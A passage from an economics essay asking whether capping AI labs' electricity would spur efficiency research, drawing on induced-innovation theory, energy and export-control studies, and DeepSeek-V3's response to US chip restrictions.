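3. The relative payoff to electricity-saving research is therefore proportional to (*T* × *R*)^((σ − 1)/σ) ÷ *T*.
4. If the relative cost of the two kinds of research doesn't change, firms shift effort between them until this ratio returns to its old level. Solving for *T* shows that it is proportional to *R*^(σ − 1).

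When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so less electricity means relatively more electricity-saving technology. The table shows the effect of halving a lab's electricity relative to its chips.

| σ | Relative price of electricity, before research responds | Relative spending on electricity, before research responds | Relative level of electricity-saving technology, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
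| 0.25 | ×16 | ×8 | ×1.7 |
| 0.5 | ×4 | ×2 | ×1.4 |
| 1 | ×2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | ×1.4 | ×0.7 | ×0.5 |

When chips are a poor replacement for electricity, the lab will pay so much to keep its last megawatts that the price rises by more than the quantity falls, and its total spending on electricity goes up. When σ is 2, the lab can easily switch to chips, so it spends less on electricity and has less reason to research ways to save it. In lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth*, Acemoglu states a more general result, that technology tends to favour whichever input becomes more abundant. A shortage of electricity would therefore reduce the relative demand for it even if σ were above one, but the research would go into making chips better substitutes.

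In the short run, σ between chips and electricity is clearly low because a lab can't use one without the other. Operators have a little flexibility, since running chips more slowly cuts power use proportionally more than it cuts speed. Over a few years, substitution becomes easier because the lab can also replace its chips with more efficient ones.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, find the same difference between the short and the long run in the whole American economy. They estimate that the short-run elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour is close to zero. Over longer periods, firms can develop energy-saving technology, which makes substitution much easier. This supports the argument only by analogy, because a data centre may differ from the average American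 business, but the difference would have to be very large for σ to exceed one.

A low σ also makes the response limit itself. As the lab learns to use electricity better, electricity becomes less of a constraint, its cost share falls, and research shifts back towards chips. Solow describes how, when σ is below one, this process usually settles at a point where the two inputs grow at the same rate after accounting for better technology. If a lab's stock of chips grew 10% a year under a fixed power cap, progress on electricity would eventually have to be 10 percentage points a year faster than progress on chips. With the quarter-circle frontier, that means 18.2% a year for electricity and 8.2% for chips. Electricity would by then account for 69% of effective cost, and a sensible lab would probably already be buying fewer chips.

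### Why more effort may not mean faster progress

In the Kennedy example, total cost falls by 19.0% a year without a cap and by 15.2% with one. The lab is still right to redirect its research, because under the cap its old research programme would have cut cost by only 14.3%. Progress is slower with the cap because the cap gives more weight to electricity, which the lab is slower at learning to use efficiently. A lab that was already improving its use of electricity faster than its use of chips would progress faster with a cap.

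Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) examines how labour scarcity affects the overall pace of innovation. Economic historians have long argued that scarce labour made nineteenth-century America more inventive than Britain. Most standard growth models imply the reverse, since a smaller workforce leaves fewer people to use each new machine. Acemoglu shows that scarcity encourages innovation if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and discourages it if the technology makes that worker more valuable.

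Acemoglu's mathematics applies to electricity as well as labour. Electricity scarcity encourages a technical improvement if that improvement makes one more megawatt less valuable to the lab. With two inputs and constant returns to scale, a technology that improves only the use of electricity meets this condition when electricity's share of effective cost is less than 1 − σ. If σ is 0.1, the share must be below 90%, so a cap would normally encourage this kind of research. The condition fails once large numbers of chips stand idle for lack of power. Electricity then accounts for nearly all of effective cost, and tightening the cap further mostly leaves less electricity for the technology to make more productive.

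The same assumptions imply that scarce electricity always discourages research on technology that improves only the use of chips. A better algorithm saves both chips and electricity, but it also makes every additional megawatt more productive, so by Acemoglu's test scarcity discourages work on it too.

A cap on electricity can give a lab more reason to save electricity but less reason to improve its algorithms. Suppose a lab's computing is worth $10 billion a year without a cap, with electricity making up 5% of its effective cost, and $8 billion with a cap, with electricity making up 30%. Under the cap, the value of using electricity 1% more efficiently rises almost fivefold, from $5 million a year (1% of 5% of $10 billion) to $24 million. The value of using chips 1% more efficiently falls from $95 million to $56 million, and the value of an algorithm that gets 1% more out of both falls from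 $100 million to $80 million.

This may seem to contradict the idea that a lab with no way to expand has to rely on better algorithms. The difference comes from an assumption about what computation is worth. The example treats each unit of effective compute as equally valuable, so a lab with less of it gains less from a percentage improvement. Suppose instead that its value has diminishing returns, and that a cap leaves a lab with a quarter of the effective compute it would otherwise have had:

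- If value is proportional to effective compute, a 1% improvement in algorithms is worth a quarter as much to the capped lab.
- If each doubling of effective compute adds the same value, the improvement is worth the same with or without the cap.
- If each doubling halves the remaining distance to some maximum value, the improvement is worth four times as much to the capped lab.

A cap therefore strengthens the incentive to improve algorithms only if returns diminish faster than in the middle case. That might be true for a lab that needs just enough capability to keep up with a rival. A lab that can sell every answer its chips produce is closer to the first case. The large labs' spending on computing suggests that they don't expect returns to diminish quickly.

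Acemoglu's model also assumes that the cost of developing technology stays the same when the input becomes scarce. That is doubtful for AI, because experiments use the same electricity.

### If labs already do all the worthwhile research

One objection is that labs already have strong reasons to economise. A stronger version is that competent labs already fund every efficiency project worth more than it costs, so an electricity cap can't improve on their choices.

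The objection is right that a cap can't make such a lab better off if it was already choosing well, because the lab could already do everything the cap allows. Acemoglu proves a version of this for a fully competitive economy with no spillovers between firms. Firms there already choose the technology that maximises net output, so a small change in technology has almost no effect on net output, and a larger one can only reduce it. Acemoglu applies the same logic to nineteenth-century machinery. If American machines would also have raised net output in Britain, where labour was cheaper, competitive British firms would have adopted them.

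But the best choice changes when the value of electricity changes. Suppose a project costs $10 million a year and makes electricity use 1% more efficient. In the example above, it returns $5 million without a cap and $24 million with one, so a well-run lab would accept it only under the cap. The cap would therefore cause more research on saving electricity, even though the lab had made no mistake before.

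A lab that redirects research gives up what the same people and machines would otherwise have produced. In the Kennedy example, progress on chips slows from 20.0% a year to 18.4%. At ordinary electricity prices, the new research programme would reduce total cost by only 17.9% a year, against 19.0% for the old one. If the cap ended after three years, the lab's costs would be about 3.5% higher than if its research had never changed direction, and it would also have lost three years of growth in power. Hassler and colleagues, who assume that total research is fixed, find a similar trade-off for the whole economy. When energy is 5% of cost, giving up one percentage point of other progress yields 19 points of energy-saving progress, but when energy is 30% of cost, it yields only 2.3. If the staff come from work on new capabilities or safety instead of chip efficiency, the loss will be harder to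 measure and could be larger.

A cap might still produce a net gain because labs learn from one another's methods without paying for them, so each may do less research than would be best for the industry. Acemoglu shows that when firms benefit from one another's research, extra innovation can raise total output. This argument is also the most defensible form of the Porter hypothesis, the claim that strict environmental rules can make companies more productive. Acemoglu points out that regulating a single firm can't raise its profits if it already maximises them, but regulating a whole industry can raise the profits of every firm in it.

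But the gain depends on labs doing more research in total. If they only move researchers from one subject to another, the industry gains spillovers in the new subject and loses them in the old one. In a simple version of Hassler and colleagues' model, the gain and loss cancel exactly.

The other possibility is that labs aren't such good optimisers. Rosenberg doubts that firms can search in every direction at once, and thinks most "attack the most restrictive constraint". In 1900 Frederick Taylor and colleagues exhibited a new tool steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of about 22 for heavy cuts. Existing machines could not withstand the strain or run fast enough, so manufacturers soon redesigned nearly every part of them. Cheaper machining had always been worth having, but the new steel made it obvious where to look for improvements.

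Thirtle and Ruttan report a reply to Rosenberg that such a constraint is just another way of describing a high shadow price. That is true for a firm that calculates perfectly, but a visible shortage may lead busy managers to make savings that would have been profitable all along, in which case a power cap would bring a real gain. Rosenberg supports this with a series of episodes like Taylor's steel, but concedes that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing".

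## What past energy and trade shocks did to research

People remember the shortages that led to famous inventions and forget the ones that led nowhere, so stories like Taylor's tool steel can't show how strongly research usually responds to shortages. Economists have instead studied shocks that hit many firms at once. The oil crises of the 1970s made energy expensive across whole economies, and export restrictions have since cut particular firms off from goods they used to buy. Export restrictions are more like a power cap because they limit quantity, but the energy studies cover several decades.

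### Air conditioners and water heaters

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), used Sears catalogues to reconstruct what American shoppers could buy between 1958 and 1993. The catalogues gave them the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters. For each product they estimated what it cost to make a more efficient model:

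log of cost = *a* + *b* × log of energy use + *d* × log of capacity

*b* is negative because an appliance that uses less energy costs more to make. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% raised the cost of a room air conditioner by about 4%, a central air conditioner by 12% and a gas water heater by 40%.

If *a* falls, all models become cheaper at the same energy use, which is a change in the rate of innovation. If *b* moves towards zero, efficiency becomes cheaper, which is a change in the direction of innovation. Manufacturers can also offer more of the efficient models they already know how to make, without changing either. Newell and colleagues let *a* and *b* depend on energy prices three years earlier, since redesigning and retooling a product line takes about that long.

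Energy prices had no significant effect on *a* for any of the products, but they did affect *b* for air conditioners. After a 10% rise in energy prices, cutting a room air conditioner's energy use by 10% added 3.6% to its cost instead of 4%. The relative effect was about as large for central air conditioners, but there was no effect for water heaters.

The effect on the rate of innovation is uncertain. For central air conditioners, the best estimate is that a 10% rise in energy prices lowered costs overall by about 4%, but the margin of error includes no effect. The price shock was also mild compared with a tight power cap, since electricity became only 24% more expensive relative to manufacturing inputs between 1973 and 1993.

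To find out how much energy prices had mattered in total, Newell and colleagues simulated a history in which they stayed at their 1973 level:

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average efficiency after 1973 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | no standards yet | 68% |
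| Share with no measured cause | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. The estimate for room air conditioners is also too imprecise to rule out that prices had no effect.

Energy prices account for a quarter to a half of the efficiency gains, but much of that share didn't come from research. Prices had no detectable effect on water heater technology, but they account for almost half of the improvement in the average model. Manufacturers must have achieved most of that by changing which of the feasible models they sold. A lab with capped electricity could similarly switch to more efficient methods it already knows, which would save electricity quickly without speeding up the discovery of new ones.

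The response to prices also became much stronger after the government required energy labels on room air conditioners and water heaters. Before that, manufacturers had less to gain from efficiency because shoppers couldn't easily see it. AI labs have less of this problem because they can measure the power they use.

The study covers only one retailer and assumes that the catalogue price stayed in a fixed proportion to production cost. It averages efficiency across the models on offer, regardless of sales, so the average rises when a manufacturer drops an inefficient model as well as when it invents an efficient one. Despite these limits, the broad pattern is clear enough. In a 1998 version, Newell and colleagues estimated that technical change had halved the combined purchase and running cost of air conditioning, and higher energy prices made little measurable difference to the pace of that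 change.

### How long the response takes

Patents are dated, which makes them useful for measuring delays. Popp sorted American patents from 1970 to 1994 by year of application and measured each energy technology's share of all domestic applications. Using shares keeps a general rise in patenting from being mistaken for a response to energy prices.

Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, gives a long-run elasticity of energy patenting to energy prices of 0.354 across eleven technologies. A lasting 10% rise in prices therefore eventually increases energy patenting by about 3.4%, and a doubling increases it by 28%. Ley, Stucki and Woerter also found 3.4% more green patents when average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. The exact match is partly luck, because the two studies count different patents, but it suggests that Popp's result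 isn't limited to the United States in the 1970s.

In Popp's model, each year after a price rise adds 0.829 times as much to the total response as the year before. About 17% of the full effect therefore comes in the year of the price rise, 43% by the end of the third year and 61% by the end of the fifth. It takes about twelve years to reach 90%.

Suppose a three-year power cap makes a saved megawatt-hour worth four times the tariff, as in the earlier example. If labs responded like the inventors in Popp's data, research on saving electricity would eventually rise by 63%, but by only about 23% before the cap ended. These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. In Newell and colleagues' data, the relative price of electricity peaked only 35% above its lowest level, and nobody knows whether the same elasticity holds for a fourfold rise.

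The delay may also differ for a lab. Popp assumes that firms predict future energy prices from a weighted average of past ones, so they take years to believe that a price rise will last. A law with a published end date would leave labs less to guess. But inventors have good reason to apply for patents early in a project, so the electricity savings come later than the patents.

Some of the early response was very fast. Americans applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975. In a 1999 draft, Popp suggests that inventors took part of this first wave "off the shelf", using know-how that hadn't been worth bringing to market while energy was cheap. The first savings under a power cap might come just as quickly from methods that a lab had already tested and set aside, so they would be a poor guide to the pace of later savings.

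Energy patenting in most fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that the easy inventions ran out. To test this, Popp estimated how likely later patents were to cite each year's patents, as a measure of how useful those patents were to later inventors. The estimates adjust for the number of later patents and for changes in citation habits. In most fields the likelihood of citation fell over time, which suggests that inventors had less to build on.

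This supply of useful knowledge mattered at least as much as prices. According to the 1999 draft, changes in the supply of knowledge changed patenting by about 6.8% in an average year, compared with 3.4% for changes in energy prices. When Popp replaced the citation measure with a simple time trend, higher energy prices even seemed to reduce energy research, because the trend misses that research gets harder fastest when prices are high and many researchers are working on the same problems. A lab with many promising ideas for saving electricity could therefore respond more to a mild cap than a lab with few ideas would to a severe one.

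### What the oil shocks displaced

If engineers start working on energy, other work may suffer. Hassler and colleagues looked for this effect in American data from 1949 onwards. They estimated two kinds of technical progress, one that saves fossil energy and one that saves capital and labour. Neither appears in official statistics, so they inferred both from prices and quantities.

They began with the observation that the share of national output spent on fossil energy follows its price closely. This is the basis for their near-zero short-run elasticity of substitution, which two methods of estimation put at 0.054 and 0.005. At any given level of technology, a dollar of output therefore needs an almost fixed amount of energy, and if the economy later manages with less, its technology must have improved. In symbols, with σ again for the elasticity:

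energy-saving technology = (output ÷ energy used) × (energy's share of output ÷ a constant)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

With σ at 0.02, the value used in the paper's first estimates, the exponent is about −0.02. Even doubling energy's share then changes the measure by only 1.4%, so it is almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy. A series derived the same way for capital and labour looks much like ordinary productivity.

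Energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. Progress in saving capital and labour slowed at roughly the time energy-saving progress first sped up, and it stayed slow until the mid-1980s. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a shared pool of research effort shifting from saving capital and labour to saving energy.

The first part of this is convincing if one takes "technology" broadly. It includes any shift towards products that need less energy, and because the measure counts only fossil fuels, it would also include replacing an oil-fired plant with a nuclear one. The growth of the service sector might explain some of the change. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing separately and found a similar but less pronounced turn in the early 1970s.

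Crowding out is harder to establish because their model holds total research fixed, which assumes that some progress elsewhere is lost. The data determine only how much. On their estimated trade-off, raising the rate of progress in energy saving from 0.1% to 2.54% a year lowers the rate in capital and labour saving, which averaged 1.28% a year over the whole period, by about 0.17 percentage points. An alternative estimate, which relies on slower movements in the data, implies a reduction of about 0.4 points.

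The slowdown could also have had other causes, since it began around 1970, slightly before the first oil shock. Some of it may not have been about technology, because an oil shock leaves factories underused, and idle machinery lowers output per unit of capital just as worse technology would. An economist who applied the same method to a lab with capped electricity could mistake chips idled by a lack of power for a decline in the lab's skill at using chips.

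Other evidence also points to some displacement. Ley and colleagues estimate that the 10% rise in energy prices increased the ratio of green to other patents by 4.8%, more than the 3.4% increase in green patents themselves. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that other patents fell by a little over 1%. Newell and colleagues found that only the direction of innovation changed, which is also consistent with displacement. In these studies, higher energy prices mostly shifted research from one area to another, though none of them can rule out a modest increase in the total.

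### When the goods stop coming

The evidence on quantity restrictions is more recent and more contradictory. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had planned to cover 77 categories of physical products but left out 18 after public comments and a review. So Liu and colleagues could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the ones left out. If both groups would otherwise have developed alike, any difference after 2007 was an effect of the rule.

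Relative to the comparison group, the restricted firms' imports of these products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of the same products from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms also did more research:

- Spending on research and development rose by 49.1%.
- Patent applications rose by 41.3%, and the number of active inventors by 30.4%.
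- Patents related to the restricted products rose by 65.1%, and patents on other subjects by 41.6%.

The increase in patents on other subjects is the clearest evidence against crowding out in any of these studies. It suggests that the restricted firms weren't taking inventors away from their other projects. But the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the increases, because they come from converting estimates on a transformed scale. Total patenting apparently rose by less than either of its two parts, which would be impossible if all the figures were exact.

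A more important doubt is whether the two groups of firms were alike. The government kept products on the restricted list mainly for their military usefulness, and many were electrical machinery, including semiconductors. Chinese firms in those fields might have increased their research anyway. However, R&D and patenting had followed similar paths in both groups before 2007. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a similar one from the comparison group, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

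Chinese suppliers of the restricted products also increased their patents related to those products by 361%, while their other patents hardly changed. The increase amounted to about one extra patent a year for every fourteen firms (0.07 per firm). Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that won customers because it had innovated since 2007 would therefore count as having supplied them all along, which could exaggerate the effect.

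*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for firms on the US Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need an American licence to receive certain goods and technologies. By 2022 the list included 345 Chinese firms. The study matched 182 listed firms with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. After a firm was listed, it produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited its patents less.

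The difference is probably largely due to what the firms lost. The 2007 rule took away products, which gives a firm a problem to solve, whereas firms on the Entity List also lost research partners, which makes a firm worse at solving problems. Their joint work with American inventors declined, and the firms that had previously worked with Americans account for most of the fall in patents. In a 2024 version of the paper, Cao and colleagues attributed the fall entirely to those firms.

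The firms also differed. Most of the firms Liu and colleagues studied were ordinary manufacturers, and many had rarely or never applied for a patent, so even a small programme could produce a large percentage increase. The Entity List includes some of China's most advanced technology companies, which had more research to lose. But the amount of research a firm had to lose can't alone explain the result, because listed firms that started with more patents suffered less. So did firms in fields where China was closer to the American frontier or depended less on foreign technology.

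Timing may also explain a little of the difference between the two studies' results. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule, while many firms joined the Entity List only in 2018 or later, and Cao and colleagues' data end in 2021. If research takes as long to respond as Popp estimates, some of the benefit may have come too late for Cao and colleagues to see. But timing can't have been the main reason, since Liu and colleagues' firms were already doing more R&D within two years.

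Cao and colleagues traced which fields of technology cite which others, and found that patenting rose modestly in the fields that sanctioned fields draw on and fell in the fields that build on the sanctioned ones. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result about suppliers. Together, the two studies suggest that some of the research a restriction causes takes place at companies that have lost nothing themselves but see a new market. Under a power cap, these might be chip designers or makers of cooling equipment, if the cap affected enough of their customers.

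In 2010, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products, which affected firms all over the world. According to Liu and colleagues, Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that the cuts led to new sources of supply and more innovation in industries that rely heavily on rare earths. Similarly, AI labs short of grid power can both install gas turbines and look for ways to use less electricity.

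Liu and colleagues also mention an older example, from a 2018 study by Juhász. The blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on French industry. This is weaker evidence for the argument about scarcity, because a blockade keeps out competitors' products as well as supplies. French spinners had a protected market in which to learn a technique that already existed in Britain, whereas a power cap on one lab would leave its competitors free to grow.

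### Applying this to a capped lab

Most of these studies count patents, but a patent saves no energy until someone uses it. In an earlier study of thirteen energy-intensive industries, summarised in *Lessons From Patents*, Popp estimated that new technology accounted for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise. The rest came from firms using more of other inputs in place of energy. The median patent saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, while the industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research for each patent. Popp warns that industries that use less energy would probably gain less.

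Linn (2006), in *Energy Prices and the Adoption of Energy-Saving Technology*, is less optimistic. When energy prices rise by 10%, new plants adopt technology that cuts their energy demand by only 1%, so technology adoption explains a fairly small part of the change in energy use in the 1970s and 1980s. Despite their new patents, the firms restricted in 2007 lost 3.4% of their sales and 5.7% of their capital relative to firms that kept their access. More research evidently did not make up for the lost imports, at least within the six years that Liu and colleagues could observe.

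To make up for a power freeze, a typical lab would need to speed up algorithmic progress by 70% or more, which is very ambitious by this standard. None of the studies measures anything directly comparable, but the only one that separates the rate of innovation from its direction found no clear change in the rate.

The delays are probably shorter in AI. An appliance maker needed about three years to redesign and retool a product line, while a lab can change its software in weeks. New chips take much longer because the lab has to wait for the designer and the factory. A short-lived cap would therefore mostly reward savings in software and data-centre operations.

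A more basic difference is that higher energy prices and the 2007 rule left firms' research departments largely intact. An air conditioner company could test as many prototypes as before, and the Chinese importers could hire more inventors. The firms on the Entity List lost something they needed for research itself, and they are the ones whose patenting fell. An AI lab with a cap on its electricity would be in between, because it could keep its researchers and their contacts, but their experiments would have to compete for power.

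## What chip restrictions did to Chinese labs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese labs have since become known for building strong models with relatively little computing power. This is the most direct evidence that scarcity makes AI research more efficient, because it concerns AI labs themselves. But it is weaker evidence than many people think, because the labs' efficiency has several possible causes and they were short of chips, not electricity.

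### What the controls limited

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The first controls aimed at Chinese AI followed in October and covered both AI chips and the tools for making them. The chip controls applied only to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the links. Nvidia's H800, made for the Chinese market, calculates as fast as the H100 in the number formats that AI uses. But the links between H800s in a machine carry only 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers.

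The Commerce Department noticed the problem within a month but took until October 2023 to fix it, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). The new rule limited a chip's total performance regardless of how slow its links were, which stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which has fast memory but, by RAND's figure, 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. It is much better suited to inference than to training.

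Later US rules aimed to limit the supply of Chinese-made chips. In December 2024 the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and in January 2025 it told chip factories to check their customers more carefully. By then TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was known to have made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted processors for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites the US commerce secretary's estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024.

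The Trump administration has since relaxed the limits on finished chips. Asia Society lists new licences for the H20 and the stronger H200, and a deal under which Nvidia shares revenue with the US government. But Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that although the US had approved H200 sales to ten companies, Nvidia had sold none to China by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. Beijing's objection therefore caused part of the shortage in 2026.

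The shortage was also never complete. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) presents evidence that leading Chinese labs, notably Tencent's, got around the controls. RAND mentions smuggling and stockpiling, and notes that before the controls began, DeepSeek acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100.

Even so, the controls were binding, in the sense used for a power cap, because they stopped DeepSeek from doing things it would have paid to do. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could have linked 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

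### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computation

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It performed nearly as well as the best American models, and the low training cost DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) caused a sensation a few weeks later.

A dense model, the ordinary kind, uses every parameter to process every token (a word or part of a word). V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one that processes every token. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts and uses only the eight with the highest scores. Processing a token therefore uses only 37 billion of V3's parameters, or about one in eighteen.

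Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's V3 takes 250 billion operations per token. Alibaba's dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model takes 394 billion, and Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes 2,448 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the figure for GPT-4.

A mixture of experts works badly if too many tokens go to the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when choosing the eight experts that will process each token. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

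V3 also needs much less memory to handle long texts, which mostly makes inference cheaper. While writing an answer, a model keeps a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Reading this record can take longer than the calculation itself. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs, a method called multi-head latent attention. Its record takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama model, so a document of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

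V3's training does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so a single very large number can force the others towards zero. DeepSeek divides the numbers into small groups and scales each group separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. The chips also lose precision when adding up many products. In one test this caused errors of up to nearly 2%, so V3's software moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

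Finally, DeepSeek reduced the time that chips spend waiting for data. V3's experts are spread over many machines, so the chips have to send each token to its experts and collect the results. During training, these transfers take about as long as the calculations, so a chip that did one after the other would spend about half its time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets the chip calculate on one batch of data while it transfers another. If nearly all the transfers happen during calculations, the same chips do almost twice as much work. However, 20 of each chip's 132 processing units then handle communication instead of the model's calculations.

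Only some of this has to do with the H800:

| Choice | What it saves | Would it help without the H800's slow links? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation per token | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory and time spent reading it | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Calculation time and memory | Yes |
| Overlapped communication | Time spent waiting | Yes, though slow links make it more valuable |
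| Limiting each token to four machines | Traffic between machines | Yes |
| Not splitting single layers across chips | Traffic between the chips in a machine | Much less |

The last choice is the clearest response to the export rule. Labs often split the calculation of one layer across several chips, which requires very fast links. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in training because the H800's links were too slow. They also describe the limit of four machines per token as designed for the H800, whose links inside a machine are about four times as fast as the network between machines. But the gap would be even wider on an H100, so it would still make sense to keep traffic inside a machine.

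A mixture of experts creates a lot of extra communication between chips, so a lab whose only problem was slow links might well have preferred a dense model. Google researchers had already trained very large mixtures of experts by 2021, and DeepSeek had used both this design and compressed attention in V3's predecessor.

But the controls also limited how many chips DeepSeek could get, and a lab with too few chips has a reason to save computation by any method. The engineering details can therefore show that the export rule shaped a few choices, but we can't tell from them how much it contributed to the larger savings.

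### What the training cost leaves out

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Those hours equal about 57 days of training on 2,048 chips. The estimate excludes salaries, earlier research, and all the experiments on designs, methods and data.

If V3's final run was 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing costs, as final runs were at the companies Denain and Wu studied, those costs totaled between $25 million and $58 million. The $10,000 listed for the last stage of training is especially incomplete. In that stage, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1-series models, and the $10,000 presumably leaves out the cost of training that model, which would count as earlier research.

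DeepSeek may also have had far more chips than it used for V3. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cites a report that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. He could not confirm the number. If it is right, V3's training used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips, and the company had perhaps half to a third as many chips as the major American labs. That would be a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than readers might infer from the $5.6 million figure.

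### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that "scarcity fosters innovation." It says American labs had so much computing power that they felt less pressure to use it well, while Chinese engineers knew they could not win by adding more chips. On this view, the controls may have sped up Chinese AI.

Amodei's main reply is that V3 was no cheaper than people should have expected. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the leading American models, a gap he equates to a factor of two in computation. By these estimates, it would be normal for V3 to cost about eight times less to train than year-old American models.

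The model to compare is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train. By Amodei's account it was only seven to ten months older than V3, so the calculation should use about eight and a half months instead of a year:

expected saving = 2 × 4^(8.5 ÷ 12) = 5.3

With the more common estimate of threefold progress a year, the expected saving is 4.4.

| If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost | V3 was cheaper by a factor of | Expected at 3× a year | Expected at 4× a year |
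|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| $30 million | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| $50 million | 9.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

V3 could be behind the trend or well ahead of it, depending on a cost that Amodei declined to give exactly, so his claim that it was "on-trend at best" is too confident. He was also arguing for stricter controls on a competitor. Still, the calculation refutes the popular story that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

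Scarcity could have affected DeepSeek even if its progress only matched the trend. If DeepSeek had fewer chips for experiments than its American rivals, it might have fallen behind without an unusual effort to save computation. Matching the trend would show at most that any such effort did not make overall progress unusually fast.

RAND, which also favours tighter controls, makes a broader case against the scarcity argument. Over twelve years, algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, and there were no export controls for most of that period. American labs also work within fixed budgets and build small, cheap models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. RAND argues that if having less computing power led to better ideas, poor start-ups would lead AI rather than companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips.

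The point about start-ups is weaker than it sounds, because start-ups are also short of money and staff. A proper test would compare DeepSeek with an otherwise identical company that could buy all the chips it wanted. No such company exists, so the best we can do is ask what else made DeepSeek unusual.

One answer is that DeepSeek had very good engineers before it had a chip shortage. It grew out of High-Flyer, a computer-driven hedge fund that Liang co-founded. Zhao and colleagues place V3 in the tradition of an earlier low-cost cluster called Fire-Flyer. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their training software from scratch and used instructions close to the chip's own machine code for some of the communication between chips. A trading firm has good reasons to hire people who can do this, whatever the export rules. Other Chinese labs faced the same rules without producing V3, so a shortage was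 not enough by itself.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese researchers' relative emphasis on saving computation rose after the 2022 controls. Their topics included compressing models, running them faster, and adapting them by changing only a small fraction of their parameters. Developers also copied the code of Chinese-linked language-model projects more often around major US policy announcements. The average rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American-linked projects.

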